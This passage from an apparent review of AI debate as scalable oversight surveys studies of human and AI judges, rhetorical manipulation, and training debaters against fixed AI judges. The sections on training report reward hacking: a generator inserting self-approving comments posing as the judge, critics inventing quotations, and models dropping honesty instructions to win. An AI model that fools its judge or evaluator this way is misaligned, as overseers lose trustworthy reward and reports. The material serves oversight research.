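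Dai also questioned which arguments could survive Bob's changes. He imagined replacing the people with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will stop, and debating whether one particular program stops. The relevant answers cover only a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could replace them all. Alice would then lose unless she could prove the answer herself, even though the oracle is never wrong.

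Dai's example depends on Bob flagging answers after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff. If he had to flag them beforehand, he couldn't target one argument, but he would have to predict people's mistakes without knowing which would matter. Either way, the rule works best for conclusions that rest on many kinds of evidence, since Bob can't replace all of it.

### Settling disagreements without a contest

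Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, also narrow a dispute to a smaller question, but their two AI systems work together. Each starts with its own answer. In every round, both identify the premise or step on which they disagree (the crux), update their confidence, and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model then gives a verdict.

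Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The averages show how often they were right:

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
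| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the more accurate model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and model pair. But most of the gain came from the second pair, and with the first pair the judges did better when they read two independent arguments. The advantage also depended on a weak judge. In a comparison using the first pair, collaboration was 6.3 points better than debate when the judges were the weakest, but about 3 points worse when they were stronger.

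The judges had little to decide, because the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 such cases. Most of the remaining errors were therefore what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which the model that was originally right adopts the wrong answer. Relying on agreement makes the method less sensitive to the judge's mistakes, but more dependent on the models' honesty and on how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

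Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and did not train them to use the method. Training could undermine that assumption. If developers rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, a judge who accepts almost any shared answer would reward false answers as readily as true ones, and neither model could gain by objecting. In debate, the zero-sum reward gives one of them a reason to object.

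## Errors measured in people who judge AI debates

An objection protects the judge only if the judge can tell good objections from bad ones. Since 2022, researchers have tested how well people do this by showing them debates on questions with known answers. They usually report the share of verdicts that were right, which does not show whether the errors came from noise or bias.

### Separating sensitivity from a lean

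Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, describes a judge with two numbers. Sensitivity is how closely the verdicts follow the truth. A lean is a preference for one verdict whatever the truth is. Estimating them takes two measurements: how often the judge sides with the first speaker when that speaker is right (the hit rate, H), and how often when that speaker is wrong (the false alarm rate, F). On the log-odds scale:

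sensitivity = ½ × (log-odds of H − log-odds of F)

lean = ½ × (log-odds of H + log-odds of F)

Psychologists often use the normal distribution instead of log-odds, but the log-odds version matches the logit rule. Sensitivity corresponds to λΔ, the judge's precision times the true side's lead. Here are two invented judges:

| | Even judge | Leaning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the first speaker when that speaker is right | 70% | 95% |
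| Sides with the first speaker when that speaker is wrong | 30% | 55% |
| Accuracy, if each speaker is right half the time | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 1.37 |
| Lean towards the first speaker | 0 | 1.57 |

The leaning judge is better at telling truth from falsehood, and would be right 80% of the time without the lean. But the lean changes how debaters should play. If they know who will speak first when they choose their answers, and a coin toss decides the winner when they agree, both tell the truth to the even judge. With the leaning judge, the first speaker always does better by disagreeing with the second, even if that means defending the false answer, which then beats the true one 55% of the time. The second speaker always does better by agreeing. In the only equilibrium, the first speaker gives the false answer 90% of the time, the second gives the true answer 90% of the time,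 and the winning answer is true 46% of the time. If the debaters learn the order only after choosing, p is 0.70 and both tell the truth.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that a drop in judges' accuracy on harder questions is similarly ambiguous. The judges may simply be struggling, or the truth may be losing its advantage, in which case debaters on both sides will increasingly argue for doubtful claims. To help researchers distinguish the two, the paper provides solutions in which experts have marked the errors. One part of the collection consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a computer program but misidentify what is wrong with it. An accuracy score would mark a judge correct for accepting such an argument.

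### The first positive results

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with longer debates. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations from it. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of the time in consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

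The 2024 paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* lists three reasons that Michael and colleagues gave for the difference from 2022. Their debates continued until the judge chose to stop, the judge could not read the story at all, and the judge could question the debaters.

In the consultancy results, average accuracy doesn't show whether judges trusted their advisers too much or too little. Dishonest human advisers deceived judges 40% of the time. If advisers were honest in half the sessions, the 74% average accuracy implies that judges believed honest ones about 88% of the time. With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges believed it 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer and only 13% when it argued for the wrong one. Judges had a sensitivity of about 1.2 with human advisers and 1.5 with GPT-4, but they leaned towards the humans by 0.8 and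 away from GPT-4 by 0.4. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie was strong evidence that it was arguing for the wrong answer, while an honest GPT-4 could never fully remove the judge's doubts.

The researchers also looked for the causes of each wrong verdict in the human debates, and a verdict could have more than one. In 46% of wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8%. But almost all the judges began without an opinion about the fictional stories, so the experiment did not test how well debate works when judges have strong prior views.

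*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates, so interaction is probably not what made Michael and colleagues' debates work. When judges were wrong, it was again usually because the honest side had argued weakly. The experimenters trained 30 people and kept 21 as judges, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, so the judges were not typical members of the public.

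### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) told debaters to target particular weaknesses in human judgment, which neither of the previous two experiments did. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had one language model accuse the culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. To make the cases hard, they chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often thought guilty. Each side described the scene, made its argument and then gave a rebuttal.

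Every story had one plain debate and sixteen manipulated ones, making 68 in all. In a manipulated debate, one side's argument and rebuttal used one of four techniques:

- Anchoring: organising the later speeches around facts from the opening.
- Verbosity: using more words and detail, and adding one more supporting reason.
- Fallacies: relying on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma.
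- Jargon: using legal or forensic terms that add no substance.

The side accusing the culprit used the technique in half of the manipulated debates, and the other side used it in the rest. The analysis covered 369 people, each of whom judged one debate and earned a small bonus if their verdict was correct.

Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used a technique and 50% of the time when the opponent did. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the estimated shift towards the side using the technique. By technique, the estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant, since each technique had only about 75 judges, and there was no evidence that the four differed. The verbosity estimate is harder to interpret, because a judge may reasonably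 give some weight to an additional reason.

The plain debates fit the pattern less well. If a technique helps whoever uses it, the first speaker's share in a plain debate should lie between 50% and 67%, but it was 71%. With only 72 judges, the gap may be due to chance. Still, the evidence is much clearer that techniques helped second speakers than that they helped first speakers.

For judges who are near 50%, a shift of 8.6 points is about 0.35 in log-odds, and Liu and colleagues' fitted value is 0.37. If the shift is the same size for every judge and both sides, it changes p as follows:

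| Verdict probability (p) with no manipulation | Only the false side manipulates | Only the true side manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 46% | 64% |
| 60% | 51% | 68% |
| 70% | 62% | 77% |
| 88% | 84% | 91% |

A judge who would otherwise be right 60% of the time ends up right barely more than half the time, while one as accurate as Khan and colleagues' judges loses only four percentage points. The false answer becomes the better choice if p would otherwise be below 59%. Given the confidence interval, that threshold could be from about 53% to 65%.

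This calculation assumes that only the false side manipulates, but an honest debater can also write at length and use technical terms. If both sides do so and the effects cancel, p returns to its original value and the true answer keeps its advantage. The danger is greater if a technique helps false answers more than true ones, or if honest debaters refuse to use it. Liu and colleagues had no debates in which both sides used a technique, so they could not test whether the effects cancel.

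Two features of the design affect how far the 8.6-point shift applies elsewhere. First, six AI models judged every manipulated debate before people saw it, and the researchers kept a debate only if the technique moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and none the other way. The shift is therefore probably larger than the average effect of such rhetoric. But a debater in training would also keep whatever worked, so the selected debates may be a better guide to what training would produce. Second, the opponent's speeches were copied from the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out that an argument was padded or a dilemma was false.

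### Noticing the manipulation

After the verdict, judges said whether either side had seemed biased in its style or reasoning. They reported bias in 55% of manipulated debates and 49% of plain ones, a sensitivity of about 0.13, which is close to guessing. Only 30% of judges in manipulated debates correctly identified the side using manipulation, and 11% identified both the side and the technique.

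Judges who correctly identified the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a technique may help people resist it. But judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who identified the biased side also found the culprit about as often as the rest (52% against 51%).

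Experience did not help either. People who knew the technique followed the manipulated side as often as those who did not, and people who were very familiar with detective stories did worse than those who weren't (42% versus 58%).

### Does speaking first help?

Liu and colleagues report a larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Across all the debates, judges' sensitivity was only 0.08, and their lean towards the first speaker was 0.45, larger than the shift from the manipulations.

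However, the order was the same in every version of a story. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the comparison between orders is also a comparison between stories. Accuracy by story is available for the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed:

| Story | First speaker accused | Judges who were right | Judges who chose the first speaker |
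|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | The culprit | 72% | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | The culprit | 66% | 66% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | An innocent suspect | 51% | 49% |
| The Missing Briefcase | An innocent suspect | 29% | 71% |

The true side spoke first in the two stories that judges found easiest. If order had no effect and the stories only differed in difficulty, assigning the order at random would still put the true side first in the two easiest stories one time in six. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 was calculated as if each judge were separate evidence about order, but there were only four stories. The first speaker won clearly in three of the four, as one would expect if speaking first helps. To separate the effect of order from that of story difficulty, an experimenter would have to run the same debate in both orders.

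### Changing people's minds

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, wrote simultaneously, and the researchers produced each debate in both orders. They did this because earlier work had found an advantage for the second speaker, the opposite of Liu and colleagues' result.

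The questions came from ten scientific and technological topics. About half the participants began with a false general view, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each participant chose between a true and a false claim about the topic, read a debate or talked to one AI adviser, and then chose again. The bottom two rows divide the reported switches by the number of people who began with each answer:

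| | Debate (92 people) | One adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41% | 51% |
| Right afterwards | 58% | 49% |
| Switched, of those who began wrong | 35% | 41% |
| Switched, of those who began right | 11% | 44% |

The adviser changed more minds than the debate did, but with the adviser, people were about as likely to switch when they were right as when they were wrong. If switching when wrong is a hit and switching when right is a false alarm, people had a sensitivity of about 0.8 with debate and slightly below zero with the adviser. Average confidence still rose more with the adviser (from 57% to 73%) than with the debate (from 58% to 68%).

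Debate therefore helped people decide when to change their minds, but their final accuracy was only eight percentage points better than a coin toss. Among those who began with the false general view, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the false claim. A debater who knew that a judge held this view would do better to argue for the false answer.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. The title's contrast between people and AI refers to improvement rather than final accuracy, since the larger models finished well ahead of the human judges. These models probably had little to learn because they already knew many of the facts.

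The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a false general view. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers had told these judges to answer from an assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so conflicting instructions may partly explain the judges' resistance to changing their answers.

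### Judges who already know the AI's answer

People can also start out biased because they trust the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online.

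Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. The written explanations suggest this happened because people often took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer, although many lacked the background to recognise such evidence. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use.

The participants were correct about 74% of the time. GPT-4 alone was correct 75% of the time, so someone who agreed with its every answer would have matched them without any ability to spot mistakes. In signal detection terms, that person would have no sensitivity and an extreme bias towards accepting the AI's answers. If the AI's accuracy rose to 95%, the same person would appear to be an excellent overseer.

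This experiment did not involve debate. In a smaller preliminary experiment, people chatted with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, and some of them also saw one argument for each answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the model alone. The paper did not test debates with several turns, in which an opponent could supply the contrary evidence that people failed to find. Its results are a reason to keep the judge from knowing which answer the AI would normally give. This is easy when experimenters assign the sides, but harder when people use an AI system every day and can guess its answer.

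### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into panels of three. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy was 46% before the debate and 65% afterwards.

In the three experiments with individual judges, accuracy after the debate was 58%, 63% and 54%. If three independent votes are each right 58% of the time, the majority is right 62% of the time. The panels therefore did about as well as one would expect if voting only averaged out random error.

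Discussing a debate did not make judges more accurate. In one condition, people read a debate and then talked about it in an online chat for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63% before the chat and 62% after.

Discussion among AI judges can do harm. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up right answers 17% of the time and wrong answers 9% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong answers 28% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so either the models or the personas could explain the improvement. Increasing panels from three judges to seven did not reliably improve final accuracy.

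Voting does not remove a bias that all the judges share, so rhetoric that sways them all the same way can reduce a panel's accuracy more than a single judge's. Suppose the debater arguing for the false answer uses one of Liu and colleagues' techniques, and each judge's chance of being right falls from 60% to 51%. If the judges vote independently, the chance that the majority of a panel of nine is right falls from 73% to 52%. The panel is still slightly more accurate than one judge, but the technique lowers its accuracy by 21 percentage points, compared with 9 for the single judge.

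### Checklists, evidence and confidence

Liu and colleagues suggest that debate judges could use a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. Researchers who studied courtroom judges have proposed similar aids. Liu and colleagues did not test a checklist, and the closest test is Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, where half the participants received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, against 74% for those without it, and they became less willing to accept GPT-4's answer when it was right. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions on the lists for wrong answers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A checklist written by people who know the subject might do better, but for the hardest questions there may be no one who knows enough to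 write one.

Directing judges to physical evidence is also less promising than it first looks. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for those who gave other reasons, but 53 of the 56 who cited it were judging the two easiest stories. Those who cited it did better than the others in *The Diamond Necklace*, where marks in the carpet pointed to the culprit (85% against 25%), but worse in *Our Quarterback Is Missing* (63% against 76%). Across all four stories, judges who cited physical evidence sided with the manipulated side 69% of the time, so attention to it did not protect them from rhetoric. A debater who knew that judges favoured such evidence would have reason to find some, however irrelevant.

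Another option is to discard verdicts that judges are unsure of. This worked well for Khan and colleagues, where dropping verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, with 94% accuracy. For Carro and colleagues, a threshold of 85% raised accuracy from 61% to 75% but discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. In Liu and colleagues' manipulated debates, however, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side. Filtering by confidence therefore works poorly when debaters can raise judges' confidence with rhetoric.

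Some rule changes would be easy to make. In a third of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after a single round or just after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's latest reasoning. Requiring one more round in both cases would give them that chance. Running each debate in both orders, or drawing the order at random after the debaters have chosen their answers, would turn a lean towards one speaking position into random error. p would then stay above one half as long as judges have some sensitivity, but with the figures for Liu and colleagues' plain debates it would be only about 0.53, which is a weak incentive to tell the truth.

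### Has anyone fitted a model of the judge?

Nobody appears to have fitted a quantal response or level-k model to people judging AI debates. The nearest equivalent is a rating system that Khan and colleagues borrowed from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first wins with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

This is the logit rule, where the lead is the difference in ratings and the precision is about 0.006 per rating point. Khan and colleagues fitted it to the verdicts of AI judges and gave each debater separate ratings for defending true and false answers. Debaters had higher ratings when defending true answers. If a debater's rating is 100 points higher for true answers than for false ones, p is 0.64 when it debates a copy of itself.

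The formula fixes the judge's precision in advance, so a more precise judge produces a wider spread of ratings. The ratings therefore cannot separate the judge's precision from the strength of the arguments. Khan and colleagues found a wider spread with stronger AI judges, as one would expect if those judges were more precise.

Liu and colleagues' statistical model uses the same curve for human judges, but its only inputs are whether a side used a technique and which side it was. It has no measure of how strong each case was, so it can estimate a lean but not λ. An experimenter could get such a measure by controlling how many verified facts each side may present, then running the same debates in both orders.

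A level-k model would also require data on what judges expect debaters to do. Michael and colleagues observed that judges usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to penalise lies heavily. The researchers also suspected that judges found a claim more credible when the opponent failed to refute it. Both habits involve reasoning about the debaters' motives and abilities, but they could fit several levels. Asking judges before each verdict how often they expect each side to lie or leave something out would help distinguish the levels.

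## What debaters learn when trained against an imperfect judge

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which rhetorical techniques to use, so their experiment shows only that judges have weaknesses a debater could exploit. Training shows whether debaters find those weaknesses on their own, and whether exploiting them wins more often than being right. Researchers use AI judges for this training because it requires an enormous number of verdicts.

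### How a fixed judge becomes a target

In each round of training, a model writes an argument, the judge gives a verdict, and the verdict becomes the model's reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make arguments like the better-rewarded ones more likely. The judge usually stays the same, so a trick that fools it once will keep fooling it, and training reinforces the trick each time. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

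A single model with no opponent shows the problem most plainly. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a fixed AI judge thought the answer was correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the true answer. For the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, 150 rounds of training had these effects on new problems:

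| Judge (parameters) | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after | Answers the judge accepts, before | Answers the judge accepts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| OLMo-2 (7 billion) | 33% | 21% | 59% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 33% | 30% | 60% | 88% |
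| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |

The best of these judges accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A model three times as large did not clearly improve under any judge either, though its accuracy rose by about five percentage points when Wang rewarded it for matching the true answers.

A judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was a better guide to how badly training eventually fooled it than how far its ability exceeded the model's. In a comparison that Wang planned in advance, training fooled one judge about three and a half times sooner than a better judge, even though the first had a larger advantage over the model it was grading. With only twelve combinations of model and judge, though, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations.

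### Adding a critic

An opponent might expose errors that the judge would miss. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that training the debaters raised an AI judge's accuracy by four percentage points. But the debaters argued for assigned answers, so the result does not show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training on an AI judge's verdicts.) Their debates run as follows:

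1. Alice, the generator, solves a mathematics problem and explains the solution.
2. Bob, the critic, writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

A single model, in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both debaters. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed. The problems resemble those in a difficult American school competition, and the judge solves about 67% of them on its own. The debating model starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. The experimenters used the true answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice for matching them.

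Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy had started to fall. She learned to add comments to her solutions that approved of her own work, written as if by the judge or an imaginary Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

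With Bob, Alice did not develop these habits. The judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with true answers as the reward, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between them. The gain is small, and it rests on four runs with a critic, three without and one with true answers. The stability matters more, because developers who lack true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

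Some of that stability may reflect slower learning. The experimenters cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch of training data improved Alice's solutions. However, both debaters seem to have finished learning. Kenton and colleagues matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Bob stopped improving about a quarter of the way through training and Alice at about 40%, and there was no sign of the two cycling through strategies to counter each other. One would expect this if training had settled near an equilibrium.

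### A weaker judge and one more round

The experimenters then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, Alice learned to fool this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in her accuracy, and letting her reply to the critique slowed it further. With the reply, her accuracy nearly matched its level with the normal judge and no reply. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, because that judge already performed well enough without it.

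Alice's solutions improved even though much of the argument about them was dishonest. In front of the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from her solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters. When Alice could reply, she also used bold text and capitals, and made accusations of her own. The dishonesty may be acceptable if developers only want the solutions, since users would normally see those without a debate. But the same model learned to play Bob, so it also practised making things up.

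### Eight votes from the same judge

Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts to make the reward less noisy. As with panels of people, averaging doesn't remove a bias that the verdicts share. Alice still hacked the judge in the runs without a critic, which also used eight verdicts.

Measurements of AI judges suggest that most of their error is bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports the correlation between the errors of copies of one model voting on the same question. A correlation of 0 means the errors are pure noise, and 1 means the copies are always wrong about the same questions. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for the stronger MiniMax models. Because n votes whose errors have correlation c are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent votes, eight votes from a Qwen3 judge are worth less than 1.1 independent votes,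 and eight from a MiniMax judge about 1.4.

Panels that mixed different families of models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. *RoPoLL*, a method for combining AI judges' scores, can tolerate corruption of up to half the panel by replacing the ordinary average with one that a few extreme scores cannot distort. This helps when only some judges fail, but eight copies of one judge tend to fail together.

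Kenton and colleagues found a further sign that a judge's weaknesses recur. A model rewarded according to the true answers earned much higher rewards on problems it had practised than on new ones. The gap was smaller for a model rewarded by the judge. They suggest this is because each mathematical skill applies to only some questions, whereas the same flaw in the judge may be exploitable on nearly all of them.

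### Keeping the game balanced

The good results depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem, whether he was right or wrong, because the judge favoured length. People in Liu and colleagues' experiment also favoured length to some extent. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrain them.

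A short calculation shows why a critic who always wins is nearly as useless as no critic at all. Alice's incentive to be right is Rad and colleagues' J, the judge's chance of accepting a right answer minus its chance of accepting a wrong one. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is fixed at 1 on the log-odds scale, and that the debaters' tricks only change how far the judge leans towards Alice:

| Lean towards Alice | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Alice's gain from being right |
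|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 points |
| 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 points |
| −3 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 10.1 points |
| −5 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 points |

Alice on her own pushes the judge towards the top of the table, and an unrestrained Bob pushes the judge towards the bottom. The incentive to be right is strongest when neither can move the judge far. Being right is still the better choice in every row, but the gain can become too small to outweigh other ways of raising the reward. Real tricks may also work better for wrong answers than for right ones, which could make the gain negative.

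A similar experiment by another team, also on competition mathematics, ended up near the bottom of the table. The critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, and a weak judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when nobody could reply. The solutions still became more accurate during training, as one would expect if the judge was slightly more likely to accept correct solutions than wrong ones.

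Several design differences could explain why that judge got worse while the one in the Google DeepMind runs held steady. Kenton and colleagues point to task difficulty. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) to hold it back. Their own model had more to learn, both about solving problems and about criticising solutions. The other team blamed the rules of its game, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest. Bob also dominated the game when his critiques had no word limit, so the two teams agree more than their main results suggest.

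A 100-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle mistake to a judge who needs the explanation. With a 150-word limit, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy held up. A stronger judge might make tight limits less necessary. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* scored how much meaningless padding sways a judge, and the score was 0.55 for a small Qwen3 model but about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

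### Does the critic need training too?

If most of the benefit came from having any critic, developers could use an ordinary model without debate training and avoid teaching one to mislead. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 using best-of-n selection instead of training. This method keeps whichever of a model's n responses does best with the judge. For each question, the model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and up to 20 replies to every critique. Choosing the best of ten random draws from a pool of 50 yields one of the top ten responses 89% of the time, so the method imitates strong pressure to win.

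On programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge favored raised the win rate but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this loss of accuracy. Also selecting the critic's most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Allowing a reply improved accuracy on the programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

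Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic. When they used critics that did not learn, Alice did no better than with no critic, or did worse. Best-of-n selection may have missed this because it only chooses among responses the model would already write. It cannot carry a trick from one question to the next, as Alice did when she began to impersonate the judge. A critic that never changes also gives a generator in training time to learn what the critic overlooks. However, the critics in Arcadia Alignment's study worked without private reasoning. They sometimes named several nonexistent flaws before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious, so the study may have underestimated what a better critic could do.

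### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

A critic can improve the judge's verdicts in two ways, by stopping it from accepting wrong answers or from rejecting right ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured both on programming problems and visual puzzles, again without training. They compared debate with a format in which a model defends its own answer and nobody criticises it. Their main score gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers:

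| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In training, this would increase the gain from being right by the same amount. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong acceptances more harmful because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrong rejections only withhold a deserved reward. Rad and colleagues' experiment with corrupted rewards also suggested that wrong acceptances are more harmful.

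The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the judge had a critique to read, it checked the solution far less often and summarised the critic's opinion instead. This rule is a reasonable guess, but it is based on only five pairings and might not hold elsewhere.

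These critics could agree with a solution, and nothing rewarded them for attacking a correct one. Training changes that. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, Bob often conceded at the start but rarely by the end. The other team's critic learned to cause wrong rejections, an error whose frequency had hardly changed in Elasky and colleagues' work. A test on untrained models can therefore overestimate how useful a critic will be once it learns what the judge rewards.

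A critic that knows the truth may still fail to convince the judge of it. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob in two ways, both using the true answers. When they rewarded him for correctly saying whether Alice was right, he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was either too noisy to learn from or too hard to persuade.

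### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Training can also change which answer a debater defends. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. She did so at first, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. By the end of training, she ignored the instruction and was about as accurate as in the normal runs, because right answers earned more reward. Reward also overrode an instruction to be honest in most runs, where the prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions but he learned to attack them.

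If debaters know the judge's opinions, training may reward them for agreeing with the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models side with the judge even without training. They asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, kept the 145 on which the models answered consistently, and then asked which side each model wanted to argue. The models frequently switched to the judge's side when the prompt described a judge likely to disagree with them, but rarely switched when it did not describe the judge.

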